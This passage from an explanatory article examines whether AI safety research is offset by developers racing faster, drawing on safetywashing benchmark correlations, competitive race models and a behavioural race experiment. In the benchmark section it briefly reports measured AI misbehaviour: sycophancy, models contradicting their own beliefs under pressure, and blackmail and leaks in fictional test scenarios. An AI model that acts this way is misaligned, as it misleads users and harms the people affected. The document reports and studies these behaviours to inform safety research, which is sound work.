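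Researchers who design such tools often check whether they reduce a model's capabilities, which is the opposite of spillover. *SEDATE* (2026), which improves safety by intervening on a core set of a model's neurons, tested seven models on five unrelated capability benchmarks to check that the method did not damage their general abilities. The same scores could reveal an unwanted gain. If the scores don't change, the method has no spillover on those benchmarks, but developers also give up little by adopting it, which makes it more likely to influence a release decision.

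### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the idea of capabilities externalities to the benchmarks that the field used to measure safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each model a single capability score, the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most. This score, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

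| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used to study human oversight of AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
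| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA was as much a test of capability as they were. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, and that a company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

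How a property is measured could matter as much as the property itself. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among language models, because it also rewards getting more answers right. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

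Later work supports the warning that more capable models are not necessarily safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from a team again led by Ren, measures honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models under pressure contradict the beliefs they state without it. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a popular ranking of models by user preference. The pattern also appears in some of the newest models. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

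*LPS-Bench* (2026), however, found that agents that followed instructions better were generally safer when carrying out long tasks on a computer, especially among commercial models.

The exact correlations also depend on which models are tested and how they are scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scientific and general knowledge with how reliably they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −44% among 21 models and −16% when the comparison was extended to 40, though the difference could be due to chance. On a test of whether models recognise unsafe behaviour, the correlation with general knowledge was 71% under one scoring rule and 16% under another. Ren's figures came from a similar number of models, so the broad contrast between TruthfulQA and jailbreak resistance is more reliable than any single percentage.

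Safety, too, is more than one quantity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren's data and found that many of the benchmarks that were only weakly related to capability were also only weakly related to one another, except for the three that measured jailbreaks. The vertical axis of the graph therefore combines properties that a technique can improve separately.

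### What a low correlation leaves open

A correlation across models is only indirect evidence about spillover. The high correlation for TruthfulQA shows that stronger models avoided more misconceptions, but a technique that corrected those misconceptions would not necessarily make a model stronger at anything else. A low correlation shows that the property can vary without capability changing too. To rule out spillover from a particular technique, researchers still need to apply it to one model and check that its general abilities don't improve.

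Offsetting can still occur after a perfect result on that check, because the check measures what the model can do and offsetting depends on what the developer then decides. The safety problems with the lowest correlations may produce the largest offsets. Larger models did not resist jailbreaks any better in Ren's data, so a company that held back a model for fear of jailbreaks could not solve the problem by waiting for a larger one. A technique that solved it would remove the reason for holding back. A company has little reason to wait for safety research on a problem that disappears as models grow.

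Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the related objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. They replied that many companies did not yet have credible safety efforts, but that the field should guard against this effect in future. Measuring capabilities externalities would not detect it.

Their proposed goal, a better ratio of safety to capability, has the same limitation. In Trammell's model, a developer with nothing to lose responds to safety work by restoring the old ratio.

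The two effects therefore need different remedies. Researchers can reduce spillover by choosing projects that don't improve general abilities, or by not publishing a technique that would mainly help companies build stronger models. Secrecy works poorly against offsetting, because a developer has to know about a technique to use it. To reduce offsetting, the developer has to change how it makes decisions, for example by adopting a risk target that becomes stricter as safety improves.

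Exposing safetywashing helps with both problems. It can redirect research away from capability work presented as safety research, and it can stop a developer from relaxing its caution in response to a safety score that rose only because its model got larger.

A legal limit on capability would also counter both effects. If a law had held both developers in the example to level 2, the technique that halved risk and made level 4 possible would have left each with a risk of 2.5%.

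## How rivals respond when safety becomes cheaper

A company with competitors has to consider how they will respond to a new safety technique. It might prefer to keep the extra safety, but trade it for capability because it expects a rival to do so. Rivals may also ignore the technique and gain ground on any company that slows down to use it.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model in full. Each team has a level of skill, which determines how fast it could build the system without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its system would not cause a disaster. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is

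score = skill − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival, so when *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is enmity, so it overtakes if *e* × *s* is greater than 0.2. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.2/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With an enmity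 of 1, the risk is 80%.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill varies at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The model shows why competitors cut safety, but it has no separate term for safety knowledge. The effect of better knowledge depends on how one adds it. Take the race with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a 60% risk:

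- If research halves the cost of precautions, the leader still gives up 0.4 of its score but now gets a safety level of 0.8. Risk falls to 20%, with no offset.
- If research halves the danger that remains at every level of precaution, risk would fall to 30% with unchanged behaviour. But skipping precautions is now less dangerous, so the runner-up is more willing to do it. The leader has to cut its own precautions from 0.4 to 0.2, and risk falls only to 40%. The offset is a third.

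### How competition uses up a safety gain

Robert Trager created the safety-performance tradeoff model with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, a breakthrough in safety knowledge makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but it also lets companies choose more powerful and riskier systems to outcompete their rivals. According to Modeling Cooperation, this competitive response can cancel the whole safety gain. Small advances may then add nothing to total safety, which rises only when companies reach the performance boundary.

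Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) uses a simple model to show how rivalry alone can have this result. In the model, a more powerful system is useful only for beating rivals, so a lone developer would take no risk. The chance of catastrophe depends on the most powerful system anyone builds, and a catastrophe harms every developer equally.

Suppose two developers compete, and winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and the chance of survival follows Trammell's formula, exp(−C/S).

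When the two are level, a developer that raises its capability by 1% gains 0.25 percentage points in its chance of winning, worth 0.0025. It also lowers the chance of survival by C/S per cent. A catastrophe would cost it 1.5, made up of the direct loss of 1 and its even chance of the prize. The benefit and the cost are equal when 1.5 × C/S = 0.25, so the developers can stop at

C = S/6

The risk is then about 15% for any S. If safety work doubles, both developers double their capability, so the offset is 100%. This happens even though neither developer has a risk target or values capability for its own sake.

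The next table adds a capability ceiling of 1. It also shows a fiercer contest, in which a system twice as powerful as its rival wins 94% of the time instead of 67%.

| Safety work (S) | Milder contest: capability | Milder contest: risk | Fiercer contest: capability | Fiercer contest: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 15% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 15% | 1 | 22% |
| 6 | 1 | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| 12 | 1 | 8% | 1 | 8% |

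When S rises from 2 to 4, risk in the milder contest does not fall, while risk in the fiercer one falls by 17 percentage points. The fierce competitors were already building the most powerful system they could, so they could not respond to the added safety by building a more powerful one. This is why Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. Such companies are still more dangerous to begin with, and the fiercer contest needs three times as much safety work to reach the 15% risk that the milder one has at S = 2.

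The figures for the milder contest are the lowest risks the two developers can sustain. In Polborn's model, the developers could also get stuck at the ceiling, because a company that backs off alone falls behind without making anyone safer. In that case, safety work would reduce risk immediately.

A safety improvement can raise total risk in the safety-performance tradeoff model, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula links performance to who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. An increase in total risk is easier to produce in Trammell's model, where the developer wants capability even without a rival.

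The effect of a safety technique also depends on who receives it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* lists cases in which more safety research can reduce risk despite competition. Risk can fall when only the leader's safety improves, or when the laggard's safety improves and the leader is already at the performance boundary. A technique that works poorly on the most powerful systems also reduces risk, for much the same reason as in Trammell's example of the medium and large systems.

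### Enmity and the turning point

The 2022 working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between two states. In each period, a state can deploy its most powerful technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. As the most powerful technology becomes safer, the overall risk of disaster first rises and then falls. It starts to fall earlier when enmity between the states is high.

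A single decision shows why. Suppose a weaker version of an AI system carries a 5% risk of disaster, and a stronger, more dangerous version would cut a state's chance of losing to its rival by 40 percentage points. The state assigns a harm of 1 to a disaster and a harm of *e*, its enmity, to losing. It chooses the stronger version if the extra risk of disaster is smaller than 0.4 × *e*. With an enmity of 0.3, it accepts a total risk of up to 17%, and with an enmity of 0.6, up to 29%.

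| Risk of the stronger version | Low enmity (0.3): choice and risk | High enmity (0.6): choice and risk |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Weaker version, 5% | Weaker version, 5% |
| 25% | Weaker version, 5% | Stronger version, 25% |
| 15% | Stronger version, 15% | Stronger version, 15% |
| 3% | Stronger version, 3% | Stronger version, 3% |

Research that cuts the stronger version's risk from 25% to 15% lowers the risk from the hostile state, which would have used that version anyway. But it triples the risk from the less hostile state, from 5% to 15%, because that state now finds the stronger version worth using. Enmity is still harmful overall. In the working paper's model it never lowers the risk of disaster, and in this example, before the research, it leads a state to take a 25% risk when a less hostile one would take 5%.

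The rise and fall in risk is fairly robust. It persists when the researchers add more states, let a disaster harm only the state that caused it, or drop the assumption that states eventually master the technology and can use it safely. The researchers suggest that scientists should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they can make a powerful technology much safer, or work on a weaker version that states might use instead.

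The shared risk also depends on the states' relative positions. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a highly hostile laggard that is close to the leader's capability will take fewer precautions to try to gain an advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, by contrast, narrowing the gap never reduces the danger, because the leader has a smaller lead to give up for safety. One reason for the difference is that the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait. A laggard that catches up has a reasonable chance of winning later with safer technology, whereas the teams in the older model choose their precautions once and one of them has to win.

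### When only cautious companies adopt a safety measure

These models mostly assume that everybody benefits from a safety advance. But without regulation, cautious companies might adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless companies carry on. The reckless companies would then take the lead, and could extend it by attracting more investment and using their stronger models to speed up their own research. In that case, safety work would make the world more dangerous even though no company had become less cautious.

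Suppose a cautious developer and a reckless one each have a 50% chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The cautious developer's system has a 10% risk and the reckless developer's has a 40% risk, so the overall risk is 25%. A safeguard then halves the risk from the cautious developer's system to 5%, but slows the developer so much that its chance of winning drops to 30%. The overall risk rises to 29.5%. If the cautious developer's chance of winning had dropped only to 45%, the overall risk would have fallen to about 24%.

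The argument therefore depends on how much the safeguard slows its user. It applies best to research that reveals a need for extra precautions. Research that makes existing precautions faster to carry out can have the opposite effect. If a faster method left the cautious developer's risk at 10% but raised its chance of winning to 60%, the overall risk would fall to 22%. The public would be safer even though the cautious developer had converted a safety advance into speed.

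According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to companies that put speed first. Several leading developers have still voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. The worry about uneven adoption also holds only if differences in caution produce large gaps in capability, and so far the leading companies have remained fairly close in capability.

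Polborn's model suggests that a cautious company might stop being cautious before it falls behind. Since the danger depends on the most powerful system anyone builds, a company that builds a less capable system than its rivals gives up some of its chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it does better by matching them. The developers all end up at the same level of capability, and the one that values winning most determines how low that level can be.

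A safety requirement that binds every developer would help whether cautious companies fall behind or give up their caution. In the example, if both developers had to use the new safeguard and it halved each one's risk, the overall risk would fall to 12.5%.

### Subsidising the cautious developer

Governments could also help a cautious developer keep up by giving it cheaper computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In simplified notation, each developer's production of the two is

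performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here, safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ shows how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

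Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, that chance rises to about 83%. If θ is 2, it falls to about 74%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

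Subsidising a single developer has less predictable effects:

- A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes. Rivals can barely compete, so the favoured developer can afford to concentrate on safety. This might not hold if the developer wanted a more powerful system even without competition.
- A smaller subsidy can increase risk. It may leave the race close enough that both developers still cut corners, while giving one of them more power.
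- Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety.

Which developer it is better to subsidise depends on why one is more safety-conscious than the other. If the cautious developer believes that safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the cautious one. If the cautious developer simply considers a disaster worse, it is often better to subsidise its rival, because subsidising the cautious developer can push the rival to sacrifice safety to catch up. Subsidising the rival gives it a lead and lets it spend more on safety, and the cautious developer is less inclined to sacrifice safety in response.

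These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so there could be untested exceptions. The study also covers subsidies for computing power, which a developer can spend on performance. A subsidy that paid only for safety work couldn't be spent that way, but the developer could still move its own money from safety to performance.

### Changing the assumptions

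The number of competitors has different effects in different models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of competitors, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

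Below the same number of companies, giving each one more resources can reduce the risk of disaster because companies can then pursue both speed and safety, but above it, more resources increase the risk. Reducing the cost of AI development could therefore make a concentrated industry safer and a crowded one more dangerous.

In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, risk can be highest with two developers, because a small increase in one developer's capability is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. If the prize is worth half the loss from a catastrophe, the risk in the milder contest from the table is about 10% with two developers and 4% with ten. But the most dangerous number of developers also depends on the size of the prize, and the same formula makes it four if the prize is worth ten times the loss. These results don't support a general rule that adding competitors either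 raises or lowers risk.

The models also differ on whether danger slows deployment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide how early to deploy, so the size of the catastrophe does not deter them. By the same logic, safer technology would not hasten deployment, and the public would keep the whole safety gain.

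In Trammell's model, the safety-performance tradeoff model, Polborn's contest and the race between states, further safety work reduces risk once every competitor is building the most powerful system it can.

The claim that a small advance makes things worse is less robust. In the two-competitor case in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states choose among a few versions of a technology, so a slight improvement can make them jump to a much riskier one. In Polborn's contest, capability can rise gradually, and the response in the example cancels the gain without exceeding it. AI developers make both kinds of choice, since they can widen access to a model gradually, but the decision to release it at all is more like a jump.

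Rivals might also respond to one company's restraint by slowing down. The Harris School of Public Policy article reports that they should do so if the company can credibly commit to slower and safer development. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. It paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round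 had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied shared the prize.

Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings. Players who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

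The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. Their analysis of four simple strategies supports this prediction, since starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent is stable at 60%, while the only stable strategy at 90% is to start with Safe and then copy. But the frequency of Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the two groups, so cutting the maximum risk by a third produced no detectable risk compensation. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but from the second round onwards the difference was not significant after controlling for players' characteristics and the history of the race.

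A second prediction also failed. The players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. When the race was level, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

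The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, and each step behind raised them by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) without each player's first-round choice in the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated pattern reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

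If companies behave similarly, a developer that converts a safety gain into speed could lead its rivals to do the same, even if the safety technique itself had not changed how much risk they wanted to take. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they found these patterns after their planned tests failed, and that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot measure how much less risk people would have taken alone. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm competitors and the public.

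## When companies let capability advance only as fast as safety

Players in the race experiment tended to copy their opponents' unsafe choices, but a company could also copy a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They compare racing (developing at full speed) with pacing (holding capability back so that safety can keep up).

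### Two companies and a safety threshold

Two companies each choose a development speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the fastest possible. They can change speed at any time and can see how far the other has got. The frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead. Safety research raises a threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk, at a constant speed *g*. Because *g* is below 1, companies that race eventually pass the threshold.

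Once the frontier passes the threshold, both companies face a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing above the threshold leaves the danger in place until safety research catches up with the existing systems.

A company's profits grow at a rate α when it races and shrink at a rate β when its rival races. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They ignore any harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find it easier to hold back if they counted some of that harm.

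Under the racing strategy, each company always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may stop and wait. Once the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed *g*.

### When pacing pays

Suppose α is 40% a year and β is 20%. If both companies race, their profits grow at 20% a year. If both pace, their profits grow at only *g* × 20%, but they avoid the hazard. With a constant hazard above the threshold, pacing is worth more to both of them when

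hazard > (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

A leader that slows down alone gives up more. If its rival keeps racing, staying on the threshold costs the leader (1 − *g*) × α in growth, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. These two amounts divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), racing is stable, meaning that neither company gains by abandoning it alone. Permanent pacing is not.
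- Between (1 − *g*) × (α − β) and (1 − *g*) × α, both strategies are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*) × α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing one.

The table shows the value of each strategy, as a multiple of current annual profit, for two companies that start level with each other on the threshold. The calculation uses a hazard of 6% a year and a discount rate of 30% a year on the companies' future profits.

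| Speed of safety (*g*) | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 6.25 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 7.14 | 6.25 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 8.33 | 6.25 | Pacing |

Companies that race under these conditions have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. Companies that pace have none.

### Speed without extra risk

If *g* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, companies that pace capability to safety speed up by the same amount, and reach a level of capability that was ten years away in 8.9 years. All of the safety gain becomes speed, as it does at a company with a fixed risk target. But the company with a 5% limit could have used the gain to lower its risk, while the companies on the threshold couldn't, because their risk was already zero. Holding capability down further would delay its benefits without making anybody safer.

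Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain. The main attraction of racing is the extra growth, and there is less of it to gain when safety advances nearly as fast as capability. In the example, companies race when *g* is 0.5 but have no reason to if *g* rises to 0.9. Better safety research would then lead them to slow down by 10%, and the hazard would fall from 6% a year to zero. This response is the opposite of risk compensation and corresponds to a positive *f* in Evans's formula.

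The result applies to research that raises the threshold faster. Research that makes systems above the threshold less dangerous has the opposite effect on incentives, because in the model a lower hazard makes racing more attractive. Suppose *g* is 0.9 and a better emergency shutdown system cuts the hazard above the threshold from 6% to 1% a year. Pacing is no longer stable, because the companies give up 2% a year in growth to avoid a hazard of only 1%. They start to race, and the chance of catastrophe over ten years rises from zero to about 10%. If the companies had already been racing, the shutdown system would have made catastrophe less likely.

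The model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so we can't use it to tell whether they would fund the research that makes pacing attractive. Each company might leave that research to the other or to outside funders.

### Why companies might race anyway

In the middle region, both companies would rather pace, but they can still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader waits on the threshold for a rival that never stops racing. The leader gets a short safe period but loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A company that expects its rival to race may therefore race too, even if it knows that pacing would be better for everyone.

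A company could test whether its rivals would also pause by pausing conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which a company stops training more capable models, moves staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. But Irving warns that the condition may be hard to apply, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about how their rivals would respond.

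Faster safety research doesn't always rule out racing either. If the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and rises slowly enough above it, racing remains stable even when *g* is almost 1. Companies that race then drift away from the threshold so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If they are already above the threshold, they must wait for safety to catch up, losing growth and remaining exposed to the hazard in the meantime. In the example with a 6% hazard, two evenly matched companies that follow the pacing strategy would wait up to about eight months if *g* is 0.8, or 16 months if it is 0.9. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would race instead.

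#### Hidden progress

Companies can develop models internally long before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A company that secretly races can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps much of the benefit even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

The longest lag the companies can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. If *g* is 0.8, pacing is sustainable with a lag of up to about 4.7 years when the hazard is 6% a year, but only about 11 months when it is 4.5%. Below 4%, pacing is unsustainable however short the lag. In the high region, pacing is sustainable with any lag, though racing is also a possible outcome in this version of the model.

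Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let an outside evaluator track their internal research, which would shorten or eliminate the lag. Such arrangements would have to cover every important competitor. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

#### A misjudged threshold

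The model also assumes that both companies know where the threshold is. If they overestimated it slightly and operated just above the true one, a constant hazard of 6% a year would expose them to the same 45% risk over ten years as companies that race, though they would believe they faced none. A small error would matter less if the hazard rose gradually from zero.

An error about the speed of safety research gets worse over time. If the companies believe that *g* is 0.9 when it is really 0.8, the gap between capability and safety grows every year by as much as a racing company advances in five weeks. The false sense of security that Guest and colleagues describe could cause either mistake. Every level of advanced capability may also carry some risk, in which case faster pacing would be somewhat dangerous even if everybody measured safety correctly.

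Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. This matters for the design of a pacing rule because, if safety research is less productive than expected, a cap on the hazard leads to a longer delay. If regulators instead fix the shares of computing power that companies may spend on safety and capability research, the delay stays the same and the risk rises. In Gan's main scenario, a hazard cap of about 1.6% a month per company keeps the delay to at most a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

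### When stopping is final

Pacing is attractive in the threshold model because a company can resume development once safety has caught up. Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two companies that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. Until then, its level depends only on how far the leader has gone. A company gains nothing by waiting in this model because safety doesn't improve over time.

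If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither has a reason to continue once the hazard is as high as the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. Each can safely stop at that point, because it knows its rival will see it stop and prefer to stop too.

Suppose progress raises a company's own profits at 40% a year, and the hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles with each year of progress. Both companies stop after three years, at a total risk of about 40%. Now suppose safety research halves the hazard at every level before they start. Stopping after three years would then carry a total risk of 22%, but the companies continue for a fourth year, which raises it to 42%. The extra year offsets about 112% of the research's benefit, so the research does slightly more harm than good.

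This result depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems continue to threaten everyone, a company that stops still faces the hazard it has created and only avoids adding to it. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies in this situation race for longer when the background danger is higher, because they have less future profit to protect. Safety research that lowered the danger by the same amount at every level would then lead them to stop sooner.

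*Racing to Ruin* finds a much bleaker outlook when companies take too long to learn that a rival has stopped. One possible outcome is then that neither ever stops, which makes a catastrophe certain. Distrust can have the same result, because both companies race forever in every equilibrium if each thinks it sufficiently likely that the other would never stop.

Faster detection doesn't always help companies that distrust each other. It makes a unilateral stop more attractive, because a rational rival will respond sooner, but it also means a company loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore prevent two companies from stopping together when they otherwise would have, and only much better monitoring makes stopping first worthwhile.

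Real AI companies can restart training after they stop, so the threshold model describes them better in this respect. Fudenberg and Koh expect the ability to restart to have mixed effects. The threat of restarting could keep companies to an earlier stopping point, but it could also sustain races that go beyond the limit in *Racing to Ruin*.

### Racing compared with a common rule

The threshold model shows which strategies are stable, but not how much pacing would slow development in practice. Gan's model of three competing companies, discussed earlier, estimates this slowdown. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

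| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every company and maximises their combined expected payoff. Even a tiny share eventually suffices, because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Racing companies choose a much larger share because each one considers only its part of the shared danger and hopes to win a commercial prize by finishing early. A racing company would accept another month of delay only if that month removed 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

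If one company alone adopted the common rule's research share, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Full and immediate publication of capability research would slow it, because no company could get ahead of the others. That result assumes that companies keep nothing private and ignores foreign rivals who could use the published results.

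#### More safety research in a race

Gan also raises each company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. Racing companies respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. The risk still falls, from 75.0% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk is 4.1%.

Here, the extra safety work uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers, and the race speeds up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers taking that computing power from capability research instead, in which case customers keep their share and the frontier advances more slowly.

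More productive safety research has a similar effect to a larger safety share. The next table gives Gan's results, with the length of takeoff worked out from the model's formula.

| Productivity of safety research | Racing: takeoff | Racing: risk | Racing: risk at the original pace | Common rule: takeoff | Common rule: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 months | 75% | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
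| 25% higher | 17 months | 66% | 63% | 58 months | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 16 months | 59% | 51% | 50 months | 4.3% |
| Twice as high | 15 months | 44% | 32% | 40 months | 3.5% |

Racing companies cancel only 26 to 34% of the safety gain by going faster, so safety research is valuable even if nobody can stop the race.

The common rule also converts safety research into speed, and it saves far more time. When safety research becomes twice as productive, takeoff is 29 months shorter and the risk still falls. Unlike in the threshold model, the faster takeoff gives up some safety, because keeping takeoff at 69 months would have reduced the risk further. But the public would still be safer than before and would get the benefits of advanced AI more than two years sooner.

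#### What the numbers assume

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk under racing and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than findings. The example also includes an estimate that government limits on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan uses that estimate to work out how productive safety research is, treating the limits as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff.

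Gan then assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and adjusts how strongly the prize rewards an early finish until the companies in the model choose that share. Gan also assumes that the prize is half of what the companies have at stake. The model's result of 69 months depends on all of these inputs.

For some inputs, no reward for finishing early makes companies choose the 50% share:

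- Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- A 12-month pause would still leave a risk above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, as opposed to developing new ones.

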